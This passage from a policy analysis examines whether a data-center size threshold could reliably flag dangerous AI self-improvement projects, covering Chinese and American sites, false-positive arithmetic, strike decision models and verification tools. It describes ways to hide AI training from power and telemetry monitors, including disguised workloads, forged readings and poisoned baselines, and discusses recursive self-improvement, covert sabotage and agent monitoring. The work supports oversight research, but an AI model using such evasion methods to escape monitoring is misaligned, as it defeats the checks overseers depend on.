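| Project | What is known or claimed | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 megawatts, 123,000 H100e | Operating, sized from satellite images |
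| Huawei, Horinger | 170 megawatts, 81,000 H100e | Operating, sized from images and company disclosures |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 megawatts, 32,000 H100e | Operating, sized from images; chip type estimated |
| Alibaba and China Telecom, Shaoguan | 10,000 Alibaba Zhenwu chips | Announced as launched in April 2026 |
| VNET, Ulanqab at full size | 700 megawatts, 388,000 H100e in late 2027 | Under construction |
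| ByteDance, Datong and Ulanqab | Two sites under construction | Claimed by a market-research vendor |
| Huawei, Horinger second phase | Up to 50 buildings | One unconfirmed report |
| Several firms, including at Yiwu | More than 100,000 Nvidia chips | Planned, with no visible source of chips |

VNET is a Chinese company that runs data centers for other firms. Epoch AI thinks the chips at Ulanqab are Huawei Ascend 910Cs. It also thinks ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use them, but labels that connection speculative. VNET describes the campus as built for large language models and training. The site is part of a plan for three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. The nine-building section now under way should be complete in late 2027 or early 2028. It would then draw as much power as Prometheus does today but provide about half as much computing capacity.

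At Horinger, near Hohhot, Huawei owns the chips. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI used colored streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, vapor over the cooling towers, and cars parked out front as evidence that individual buildings were running. It excluded the campus's northern zone because the cooling there was too weak for AI hardware, so a trigger based on the campus outline would have overstated the site. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 104,000 H100e by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 by early 2028. The first figure would give China a second site above 100,000. On November 6, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Its later estimate for Colossus 2 lowers that to between 5 and 6%.

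Zhangbei is a warning about how much rests on the choice of chip. The analysts could see the chillers on the roofs, and in December 2025 they even noticed snow lying in some of the fan holes, a sign that those units were off. They could not see the chips. They now assume Nvidia H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. Three campuses of nearly the same power show the effect:

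- Meta's Rosemount site has 178 megawatts and 216,000 H100e, with Nvidia B200 chips.
- Horinger has 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e, with Huawei chips.
- Zhangbei has 169 megawatts and 32,000 H100e, with H20s.

If Zhangbei held B200s instead, the same buildings would have around 205,000 H100e. An American analyst who was unsure which chips Alibaba had obtained could not tell whether the site was far below a 100,000-H100e threshold or about twice the threshold.

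The smaller and vaguer entries support the same conclusion. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud unit presented the Shaoguan facility, with 10,000 of the company's own chips, as the first of its scale in the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. An American company would be unlikely to announce a cluster of that size. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists the ByteDance sites as under construction, but this is only a lead for satellite analysts to check. Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* found no evidence that the firms could get the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in their plans.

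Chip supply explains most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026, about 1.5 million of them, will total 880,000 H100e. Even if the company put that whole year's output into one building, it would fall well short of Colossus 2.

### Why China's real total is uncertain

The thinner public record on Chinese sites may explain why so few of them appear in Epoch AI's data. A stricter filter cannot explain it, because Epoch AI uses a lower inclusion threshold outside the United States.

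Official Chinese totals suggest that much of the country's computing power is outside the three campuses that Epoch AI sizes, at Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, an article for the consultancy Sinolytics, cites a national figure of 788 exaflops by June 2025, or 788 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in 16-bit format. That equals roughly 800,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed. Only Horinger was running at that date, and it had 19,000 H100e. Even at their latest sizes, the three campuses total 236,000 H100e, less than a third of what China claimed 17 months earlier.

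Tao also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, a ratio of a little under five to one. The count of sites above 100,000 H100e is much more uneven, at 33 to one. Chinese computing power may be scattered over many small and medium sites, or some large Chinese sites may be missing from the count. The Shaoguan announcement supports the first explanation, since a company would not promote a 10,000-chip cluster as an achievement if 100,000-chip clusters were common, but it cannot rule out the second. If China's capacity is scattered, a size threshold produces few false positives there but may miss a project that runs over several sites. If large campuses are hidden, false positives and missed projects could both be more common than any public count suggests.

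The state program "Eastern Data, Western Compute" adds to the difficulty. It began in 2021, includes Zhangbei, and steers data centers away from the crowded coast toward interior regions with cheap land and renewable power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025), an analysis for the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, reports that China had 633 hyperscale and large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023. Taipei Times (2026) describes dozens of new data centers in Guizhou Province, including Huawei's largest, and reports that China is on course to nearly double its data center capacity within five years. Most of that capacity may not be for AI, but a foreign analyst looking for one dangerous project would have to sort through all of it.

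Remote Chinese sites have commercial attractions, even when the central government wanted a campus built there and it might look like a state project from Washington. Chen reports in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that low power prices and cool weather draw firms such as Alibaba. An interviewee estimates the electricity savings at 5 billion yuan ($741.5 million) a year compared with data centers of the same scale in other cities. An American company would go to Ulanqab for the same reasons. But a corporate name on the building, which works well as a test for American sites, is weaker evidence of who decided to build in China because of state planning.

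A campus's location also may not show who uses it. The third country in the counts is Malaysia, where the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor had about 280,000 H100e in June, more than twice as much as the largest known Chinese site. Epoch AI named no user for that campus or for Oracle's campus at Batam in Indonesia, which had 84,000. Either a Chinese or an American company could rent capacity at sites like these. A threshold that covered only sites in China would miss a Chinese tenant in Malaysia, but extending it to Malaysia would mean threatening a third country over a customer whose nationality outsiders may not know.

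### Whether one threshold can spare routine sites in both countries

A threshold of 100,000 H100e fails in the United States because 33 sites exceed it. In China, only Ulanqab exceeds it, by a margin within ordinary measurement error.

Every known Chinese site is well below a threshold of 250,000 H100e, but 11 American sites and the campus in Malaysia are above it. The Chinese sites would all stay below it for about a year, until Ulanqab approaches 388,000 H100e. If the threshold were raised to just above Ulanqab's planned size, seven American sites would exceed it today.

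To exclude every known site in both countries, a limit would have to exceed 1,475,000 H100e now and 4.1 million by early 2028. Such a limit would hardly constrain China, which could make a real bid for dominance while staying well below it. The largest known Chinese campus could grow twelvefold without crossing the limit, and filling a site of that size would take Huawei's entire production for more than a year and a half at the 2026 rate.

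Measuring power instead of computing capacity makes the comparison worse for China. Its chips do less work per megawatt, so Chinese sites reach a power limit with less computing capacity. A 150-megawatt limit would flag all three Chinese campuses that Epoch AI has sized, though only one has more than 100,000 H100e. A 200-megawatt limit would flag Ulanqab, with 123,000 H100e, but not the Arizona campus in Epoch AI's *Google Mesa*, which has 290,000 H100e on 183 megawatts.

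A separate threshold for each country would fit the numbers better. The United States could set a limit of 250,000 H100e for China and, for the moment, expect few false positives among the sites it can see. Any useful limit that China set for the United States would also catch commercial campuses. Commercial false positives are therefore a strong argument against a Chinese size trigger for American sites but, on present public data, a fairly weak one against an American trigger for Chinese sites.

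That imbalance depends on policies that could change quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, enough to build some of the largest AI data centers in the world. A Chinese hyperscaler that bought those chips with US approval to serve its own customers would then also exceed the 250,000 limit.

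## Working out how often a flag would be right

If a threat is aimed at intelligence recursion, flagging a campus that is used to answer customers' questions is a false positive. But the companies that own such campuses also train frontier models, and they increasingly use AI to do the research for the next ones. The same campus may be used to serve customers and to run that research in the same week.

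### How much research AI does inside the laboratories

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. The figure for research uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels in between. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

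By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Anthropic already runs three times that many agents, but says they lack the necessary autonomy.

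On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

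Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes more modest progress than its title suggests. It reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor, but very little high-level planning by agents. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* points out that this figure adds up agents running in parallel and does not mean that each one produces a researcher's output. A human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

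All of these figures are self-reported. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, finds in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided one outside check by spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that human researchers remained in control.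 According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, so a company's own account can be too low as well as too high.

Readers cannot fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign analyst with pictures of roofs and cooling units would be far less able to tell assisted research from autonomous research.

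### Two readings of the same flag

Suppose a size threshold flags a campus where a company serves a chatbot, trains its next model and runs thousands of research agents. One could call the flag false because the site is commercial. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports this reading because its definition of recursion excludes research in which AI only assists people, which is the kind both laboratories describe. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

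On the opposite reading, the flag is correct because commercial firms are themselves running the project to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* also supports this reading, describing several "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence as already under way, with funding from some of the world's most powerful corporations. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." On this view, customers fund the project, and their presence doesn't show that the flag is false.

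Recent events have strengthened the second reading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on METR's findings, gives a naive extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though it notes that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. A government that believed this extrapolation would see little point in waiting until AI R&D no longer involved any humans.

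For a threat aimed at recursion, the first reading fits the public evidence better. Planning to automate research is different from having done it, and every source with inside access still finds people in charge. The second reading also destroys the assurance that a company that complies will be left alone, because if being a frontier AI company is the offense, such a company can comply only by leaving the business.

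The first reading also has a weakness, because a flag that is false one week could be true the next. KultureGeek reports that when concern grew over the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra models, the company cut their share of its chips by 59.2% in a week and gave much of that capacity to other models.

The success rate depends more on which reading analysts choose than on how precisely they measure sites. On the strict reading, no American campus above 100,000 H100e is known to be a dangerous project, so every flag is false. On the broad reading, Google and Meta own 21 of the 33 flagged American campuses, and Anthropic and OpenAI use another 11. All four companies develop frontier models, so as many as 32 of the 33 flags (97%) could be true.

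### The base rate

The arithmetic below uses the strict reading but assumes that somebody has started a recursion. Suppose 25 sites exceed the threshold, the number known to exceed 100,000 H100e in June 2026, and exactly one of them is dangerous. The base rate, the share of observed sites that are dangerous, is then 1 in 25. A state that goes by size alone will be right about a flagged site 4% of the time.

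More evidence can raise that figure. Imagine a second sign, something other than size that an observer can check, such as unusual secrecy or security. Suppose it appears at 80% of dangerous sites and also, misleadingly, at 10% of routine ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a site with the second sign is dangerous:

Chance = (base rate × 80%) ÷ (base rate × 80% + (1 − base rate) × 10%)

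With a base rate of 4%, the chance that a flag is right is 0.032 ÷ 0.128, or 25%. Out of 25 sites, one is dangerous and 24 are routine on average. The dangerous site has an 80% chance of showing the sign, so it produces an average of 0.8 correct flags. Each routine site has a 10% chance, so the 24 together produce an average of 2.4 wrong flags. Wrong flags therefore outnumber correct ones by three to one, even though the sign is eight times as common at dangerous sites.

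The chance that at least one routine site shows the sign is 1 − 0.9<sup>24</sup>, or 92%. If only 1% of routine sites showed the sign, a site with the sign would have a 77% chance of being dangerous, and the chance of at least one false positive would fall to 21%.

All of these inputs except the count of 25 are assumptions. Changing them one at a time from the version with a 10% error rate shows which ones matter.

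| Assumption changed | Chance that a marked site is dangerous | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92% |
| The sign appears at 1% of routine sites | 77% | 21% |
| The sign appears at 20% of routine sites | 14% | Over 99% |
| The sign appears at only half of dangerous sites | 17% | 92% |
| 35 sites exceed the threshold | 19% | 97% |
| Five of the 25 sites are dangerous | 67% | 88% |
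| There is only a one-in-ten chance that any of the 25 is dangerous | 3% | 93% |

The last row may be closest to the present. A starting probability of 4%, or one dangerous project among 25 sites, assumes that somebody has begun a recursion and that it is happening at a site the observer knows about. If neither is certain, 4% is too high.

Of the sign's properties, its error rate on routine sites has the largest effect on how often a flag would be right, and that rate would be very hard to establish. If analysts tested the sign on 24 campuses known to be routine and it appeared at none of them, the true error rate could still be almost 12% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 1% would require testing about 300 routine campuses without a single mistake, and fewer than 300 campuses of this size exist. The 80% figure is even harder to check, because nobody has a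 confirmed recursion project to test the sign on.

A state would check sites repeatedly, and each check is another chance for error. If it checked 24 routine sites every month, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false positive within a year would be 94%. Real errors would probably be less independent. A site that looked suspicious in March for some harmless reason would look suspicious in April too, so repeat checks would add fewer new false positives over the year. But correlated errors can also affect many sites at once, since companies such as Meta build the same hall repeatedly. If a feature of that design triggered a flag, every copy would be flagged.

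Jason Ross Arnold's example in AI Frontiers of China stockpiling chips for a cloud service shows how an analyst can have the facts right and still draw the wrong conclusion. Washington notices that a dangerous project would need chips but forgets that a cloud service needs them too. Suppose that 90% of dangerous projects would stockpile chips, and so would 60% of ordinary cloud builders. Stockpiling is then only one and a half times as likely at a dangerous project, so seeing it raises the 4% chance of a dangerous project to about 6%.

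### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Raising the threshold would flag fewer sites, but it would not by itself make the remaining flags more likely to be right. An increase from 100,000 to 500,000 H100e would have cut the late November count from about 35 sites to 6.

If one dangerous project is equally likely to be at any of the 35 sites, a flag at the lower threshold has a 1-in-35 chance of being right, or 3%. The higher threshold flags only 6 of these sites, and the chance that the project is at one of them is 6 in 35. Each flag therefore still has a 3% chance of being right, but the chance of missing the project rises from zero to 83%.

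A higher threshold makes each flag more reliable only if dangerous projects are more likely to be at the largest sites. They may well be, since recursion would use a lot of computing power. If each site above 500,000 H100e were five times as likely to hold the project as each site below, a flag at the higher threshold would be right about 8% of the time. The threshold would still miss the project about half the time.

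Renting weakens the link between the size of a site and the size of a project. A project that needs 150,000 H100e might rent half of a 300,000 H100e campus. A campus threshold of 250,000 would flag the whole site, including whoever rents the other half, while a threshold of 500,000 would miss it. Applying the lower threshold to each tenant's own cluster wouldn't help, because this tenant falls below it and an outsider would need the lease to know the cluster's size.

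Some misses would happen wherever the cluster-size threshold was set. In Arnold's example, American spy agencies fail to notice that China has adopted a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first. Lowering the threshold would flag more routine sites without revealing the new architecture. Arnold also expects a state to use disinformation to understate its progress, which would make misses more likely among the projects most worth finding.

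### When a state would act

A 4% chance of being right sounds far too low to justify an attack. Whether a government would see it that way depends on what it expects each mistake to cost. Four quantities are enough for a simple model:

- *p* is the chance that the site is dangerous.
- *F* is the cost to the attacker of attacking a harmless site.
- *M* is the cost to the same state of letting a dangerous project succeed.
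- *q* is the chance that an attack stops a dangerous project.

If the state does nothing, it loses *M* whenever the site is dangerous, so its expected cost is *pM*. If it attacks, it pays *F* when the site is harmless, and it still loses *M* when the site is dangerous and the attack fails. The expected cost of attacking is therefore (1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *q*)*M*. Attacking is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pqM*

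which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *qM*)

The rule turns each probability from the previous calculation into a statement about how bad a miss would have to be.

| Chance that the site is dangerous | A miss must cost more than this, if attacks always work | The same, if attacks work half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (size alone) | 24 × *F* | 48 × *F* |
| 25% (second sign, 10% error) | 3 × *F* | 6 × *F* |
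| 77% (second sign, 1% error) | 0.3 × *F* | 0.6 × *F* |

An ordinary policy dispute would never reach a ratio of 48, but the advocates of deterrence describe a miss as the possible end of a state's independence, and Arnold calls the harm existential. A government that thought a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken attack, and gave its attack an even chance of working, would act on any probability above 0.2%, so 4% would be twenty times its threshold.

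Fear on that scale also makes further evidence nearly useless. Suppose the government checks a flagged site for the second sign and does not find it. Under the original assumptions, the chance that the site is dangerous drops from 4% to 0.9%. That is still above the 0.2% threshold, so under the rule the government should still attack. A company could be open about its site, pass the check and remain a target.

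The model leaves out an option that matters a great deal, which is to wait and learn more. Arnold presents the choice facing a frightened state as one between waiting for clearer information and attacking at once, on the theory that retaliation might cost less than lasting domination by the rival. How dangerous it is to wait depends on how fast a recursion would move. Suppose that a month of further spying would settle what the site is, and that a dangerous project has a 2% chance of becoming unstoppable during that month. Attacking now then makes sense only if

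*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + 0.02 × *qM*)

For the government that fears a miss 1,000 times as much as a mistake, the required probability rises from 0.2% to about 9%. A 4% chance is no longer enough, so the better course is to keep watching.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which suggests there would usually be time to wait. Arnold worries about a much faster takeoff, perhaps within days, in which case the 2% would approach 100% and the original rule would apply again. Neither side can cite a past recursion as evidence. CSET concludes that observers may find it hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance, which suggests that officials would have to choose the number with very little to guide them.

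### How retaliation changes the calculation

The harm from a mistaken attack depends partly on how the victim responds. A state might rate the harm of a miss at 100 units and give its attack a 50% chance of working. If a mistake would cause only a diplomatic quarrel, rated at 1 unit, the state attacks whenever the probability that the flag is right exceeds 2%, and size alone is enough. If the rival would retaliate by sabotaging data centers, rated at 5 units, the required probability is 9%. If a wider conflict would follow, rated at 20 units, the required probability is 29%, and even a site with the second sign (at a 10% error rate) falls short.

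A rival might retaliate whether or not the suspicion was correct. If the retaliation did the same harm in both cases, the condition would become *p* > *F* ÷ *qM*, and the last figure would rise from 29% to 40%. In Arnold's cloud-service example, China has strong reason to retaliate because it knows that it was not doing what Washington feared. American officials would have set *F* too low if they had counted only the losses from a failed operation. Arnold also suggests that sabotage plans could start automatically, in which case nobody would weigh the harm first.

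Covert sabotage, by contrast, lowers the probability at which a state would act. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states improve their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, partly because some attacks leave few signs of intrusion. Training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them, and the paper predicts minimal diplomatic fallout. Sabotage would have the advantage of avoiding bombing, but *F* measures the attacker's losses, not the victim's. If a secret operation against a harmless site meant a loss of only 0.1 units for the attacker in the example above, the state would act on any probability above 0.2%. It could then interfere with all 25 flagged sites, 24 of them routine, and consider each operation worthwhile.

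Gathering information also has a low *F*, and a loose rule does less harm there. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents works this way. Raj reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human. The company can tolerate many needless flags because each one leads only to another look. An intelligence agency could use a size threshold the same way. The 4% could justify pointing a satellite at a campus, but it would be a poor reason to damage the campus.

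Hendrycks and Khoja object to treating problems like these as faults of MAIM. They argue that poor visibility and miscalculation come with any race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack on bad evidence even if nobody had proposed a deterrence scheme. They expect clear escalation steps, dialogue and inspections to reduce the danger. They are right that any government watching a rival's data centers would face the low base rate. Inspections could also raise *p* at a guilty site and lower it at an innocent one, which a size threshold cannot do. But a published size threshold adds a problem that the race alone doesn't create. Once a state has promised to respond above a certain number, it loses credibility if it ignores a harmless site above that number, so it has a reason to act whether or not the site is dangerous.

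A false flag also becomes more likely as more states watch. *Superintelligence Strategy* says a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk," so the decision falls to the most fearful or worst-informed rival. If three states watched the same 24 routine sites, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each site, the chance of at least one false flag would be 52%, compared with 21% for a single state.

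## Telling commercial service from a dangerous project

A size flag is much more useful when combined with a second kind of evidence that appears at most dangerous sites and very few routine ones. A foreign state can gather some candidate evidence by itself, such as drone pictures and intercepted messages. Other candidates, such as chip counts and power meter readings, require the host to grant access to the site, and these reveal the most about how the site uses its chips.

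### Different work on identical chips

In each step of training a model, the chips make predictions from a batch of data, calculate how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the errors, and adjust those numbers. In a large run, thousands of chips must exchange results before the next step can start. Answering customers' requests, called inference, involves only the predictions. The requests are largely independent of one another, so the chips have less need to coordinate.

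Automated research uses both training and inference, and so would an intelligence recursion. An agent that reads results and writes code is running inference, just like one that helps a paying customer with programming. The experiments a research agent launches are often training runs. Even a perfect detector of training would therefore miss a campus full of research agents whose experiments ran elsewhere, and it would flag a company training its next chatbot.

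### Signs an outsider can collect

Every sign that a state can look for without permission also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady power draw day and night | Training or internal work, not customer demand | Operators fill quiet hours with training and bulk jobs |
| New cable routes between buildings | Many chips working on one job | Commercial training across buildings, or shared storage |
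| No known customers | An internal project | The tenant's contract is secret |
| Tight security and a remote site | Something to hide | Trade secrets, cheap land and power |
| Fortification | Preparation for an attack | Fear of drones, or of the deterrence threat itself |

Drone images add a little information to satellite pictures. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a data center is running and what cooling and power equipment it has. The heat shows that the computers are busy, but it doesn't show what they are being used for.

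Customers are harder to trace than buildings. Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to show who uses it and how much they use, because rental deals are often secret. A project's effects may not reveal it either. In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a violator who used its AI only internally, for example on AI research, could delay the economic and scientific effects that outsiders might otherwise notice.

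Network traffic would be better evidence if a verifier could measure it. A campus that serves the public has to receive questions and send back answers, while a closed research project can keep most of its output inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a secure device on the link between a data center and the outside world to capture traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic, and the host would have to let someone install the device. It also would not help find undeclared sites.

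Security and remoteness are poor signs of a dangerous project, partly because advocates of deterrence recommend them. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to put large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger the population. It also advises AI companies to protect their models from theft with layered security and insider-threat programs. A company that followed this advice would look, from a distance, much like one with a secret project.

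Burying a data center is stronger evidence of a dangerous project. The same authors estimate that underground construction takes three to five times as long as usual and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, which few firms would accept for ordinary business. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that hardened its project and ignored demands to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. Lighter protection is much weaker evidence, because any operator in the Gulf has had a commercial reason to shield its buildings since Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers there. A dangerous project could also avoid attention by staying above ground. Using heavy fortification as the test would therefore produce few false positives but probably miss many dangerous projects.

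### Spies, employees and chip records

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. The technical layers are security features in chips, devices that tap data passing between them, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The layers that depend on people are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They list only intelligence as something a state may be able to do alone.

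Intelligence gathering is also the best outside source on a project's purpose. A stolen planning document could reveal whether people or AI systems direct the research. Hendrycks and his coauthors think one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a rival can plant false documents, and analysts can misread real ones. An accuser that wants to protect its sources also cannot easily show its evidence to third parties, which Baker and colleagues list as one of the method's main drawbacks.

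Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews also require the host to make its staff available.

Chip records show only how much hardware a site or country has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. It cites 2025 data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million could be traced only to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites can't fill the whole gap because they reliably find only data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

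An honest inventory of a flagged site would show which chips were inside. Alibaba's Zhangbei campus was so hard to size because that was unknown. Someone would still have to check the inventory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspection could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none left the building.

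A remote alternative would verify each chip's location by measuring how quickly it answered servers around the world. Its weak point is that anyone who extracted the secret key identifying a chip could make that chip appear to be somewhere else. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect the method to locate chips to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify a country but not a campus, and neither method would show what the chips were doing.

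### Reading the work from the electricity

Researchers made progress in 2026 on identifying what a chip is doing without reading its code, though mostly for single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips briefly when it updates the model's weights.

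Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to a few of the model's parameters into a stream of ordinary inference, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

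Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead of the probe use nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw, taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp cite an average accuracy of 98.2% for this method across 20 families of disguise, but only 43% in the hardest case. The larger problem for a suspicious state is that the operator's own software reports the readings and could forge them.

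Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording the permitted work on one H200 and flagging anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes Kimpson hid among stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the same rate on 100,000 chips would mean more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a small sample of chips and prevent the operator from keeping hidden work off them.

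The method also depends on the initial recordings being free of training. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm level, detection of one form of hidden training fell to zero. The monitor still caught training that ran openly, so an inspector who tested it with open training would have thought it was working.

All three methods depend on readings from individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead study what a meter on a whole site's electricity supply could detect. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the site's power rises and falls with them. In simulations, their method tracked this rhythm as it drifted and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations.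 The meter must take at least two readings a second, so billing records that average over many minutes would be useless.

An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The best version of this method went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, but in a small test it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also flatten the load. Operators may install one to protect the grid, so its presence would not prove intent to deceive.

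Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real facility, and they acknowledge that it detects a rhythm rather than training itself. Servers that only read incoming prompts could produce a similar rhythm, and so could bulk jobs such as testing a model on thousands of questions. The method might therefore flag an inference site as a training site.

Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart suggest, is to let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but restrict their connection to everything else. Text replies would still get through, but the much larger exchanges that training requires would not. They think this needs physical access and only minor changes to existing technology.

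These methods all concern training. None would distinguish a company's research agents from a customer's coding agents, the distinction that matters most to a state worried about recursion. Scher and Thiergart's limit would hardly hinder research agents, which can do much of their work by exchanging text and code.

### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

A full inspection system would combine several of these tools. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, the operator declares its large jobs. Inspectors rerun random pieces of them on a small cluster that both sides trust and check that the results match. Sensors estimate the site's total computing. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that total, too little computing remains for a hidden project. The inspectors can also check whether the declared code and data follow the agreed rules, and the trusted cluster could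 protect trade secrets by reporting only whether the job complies.

Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that AI inspectors could read code and commands on site and then issue a simple verdict, an idea they call speculative. Baker and colleagues see another advantage in being able to wipe an AI inspector's memory afterward.

Checks like these could in principle address recursion, because the declared jobs would include the research agents' instructions and output. But most of the technology they need does not exist. Baker and colleagues conclude that violators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the methods they survey to need years of development. Human inspectors are available now, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on them.

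American companies have begun to offer some access voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

A rival state could learn something from such evaluators but could not safely rely on them. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can limit what outsiders see or publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment. Beijing would also have little reason to trust evaluators invited by American companies. Evaluators inside two companies could not rule out a secret government project elsewhere. Evaluators from countries that both sides accepted, reporting to both governments, would be more convincing. Baker and colleagues suggest a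 partial version of this, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

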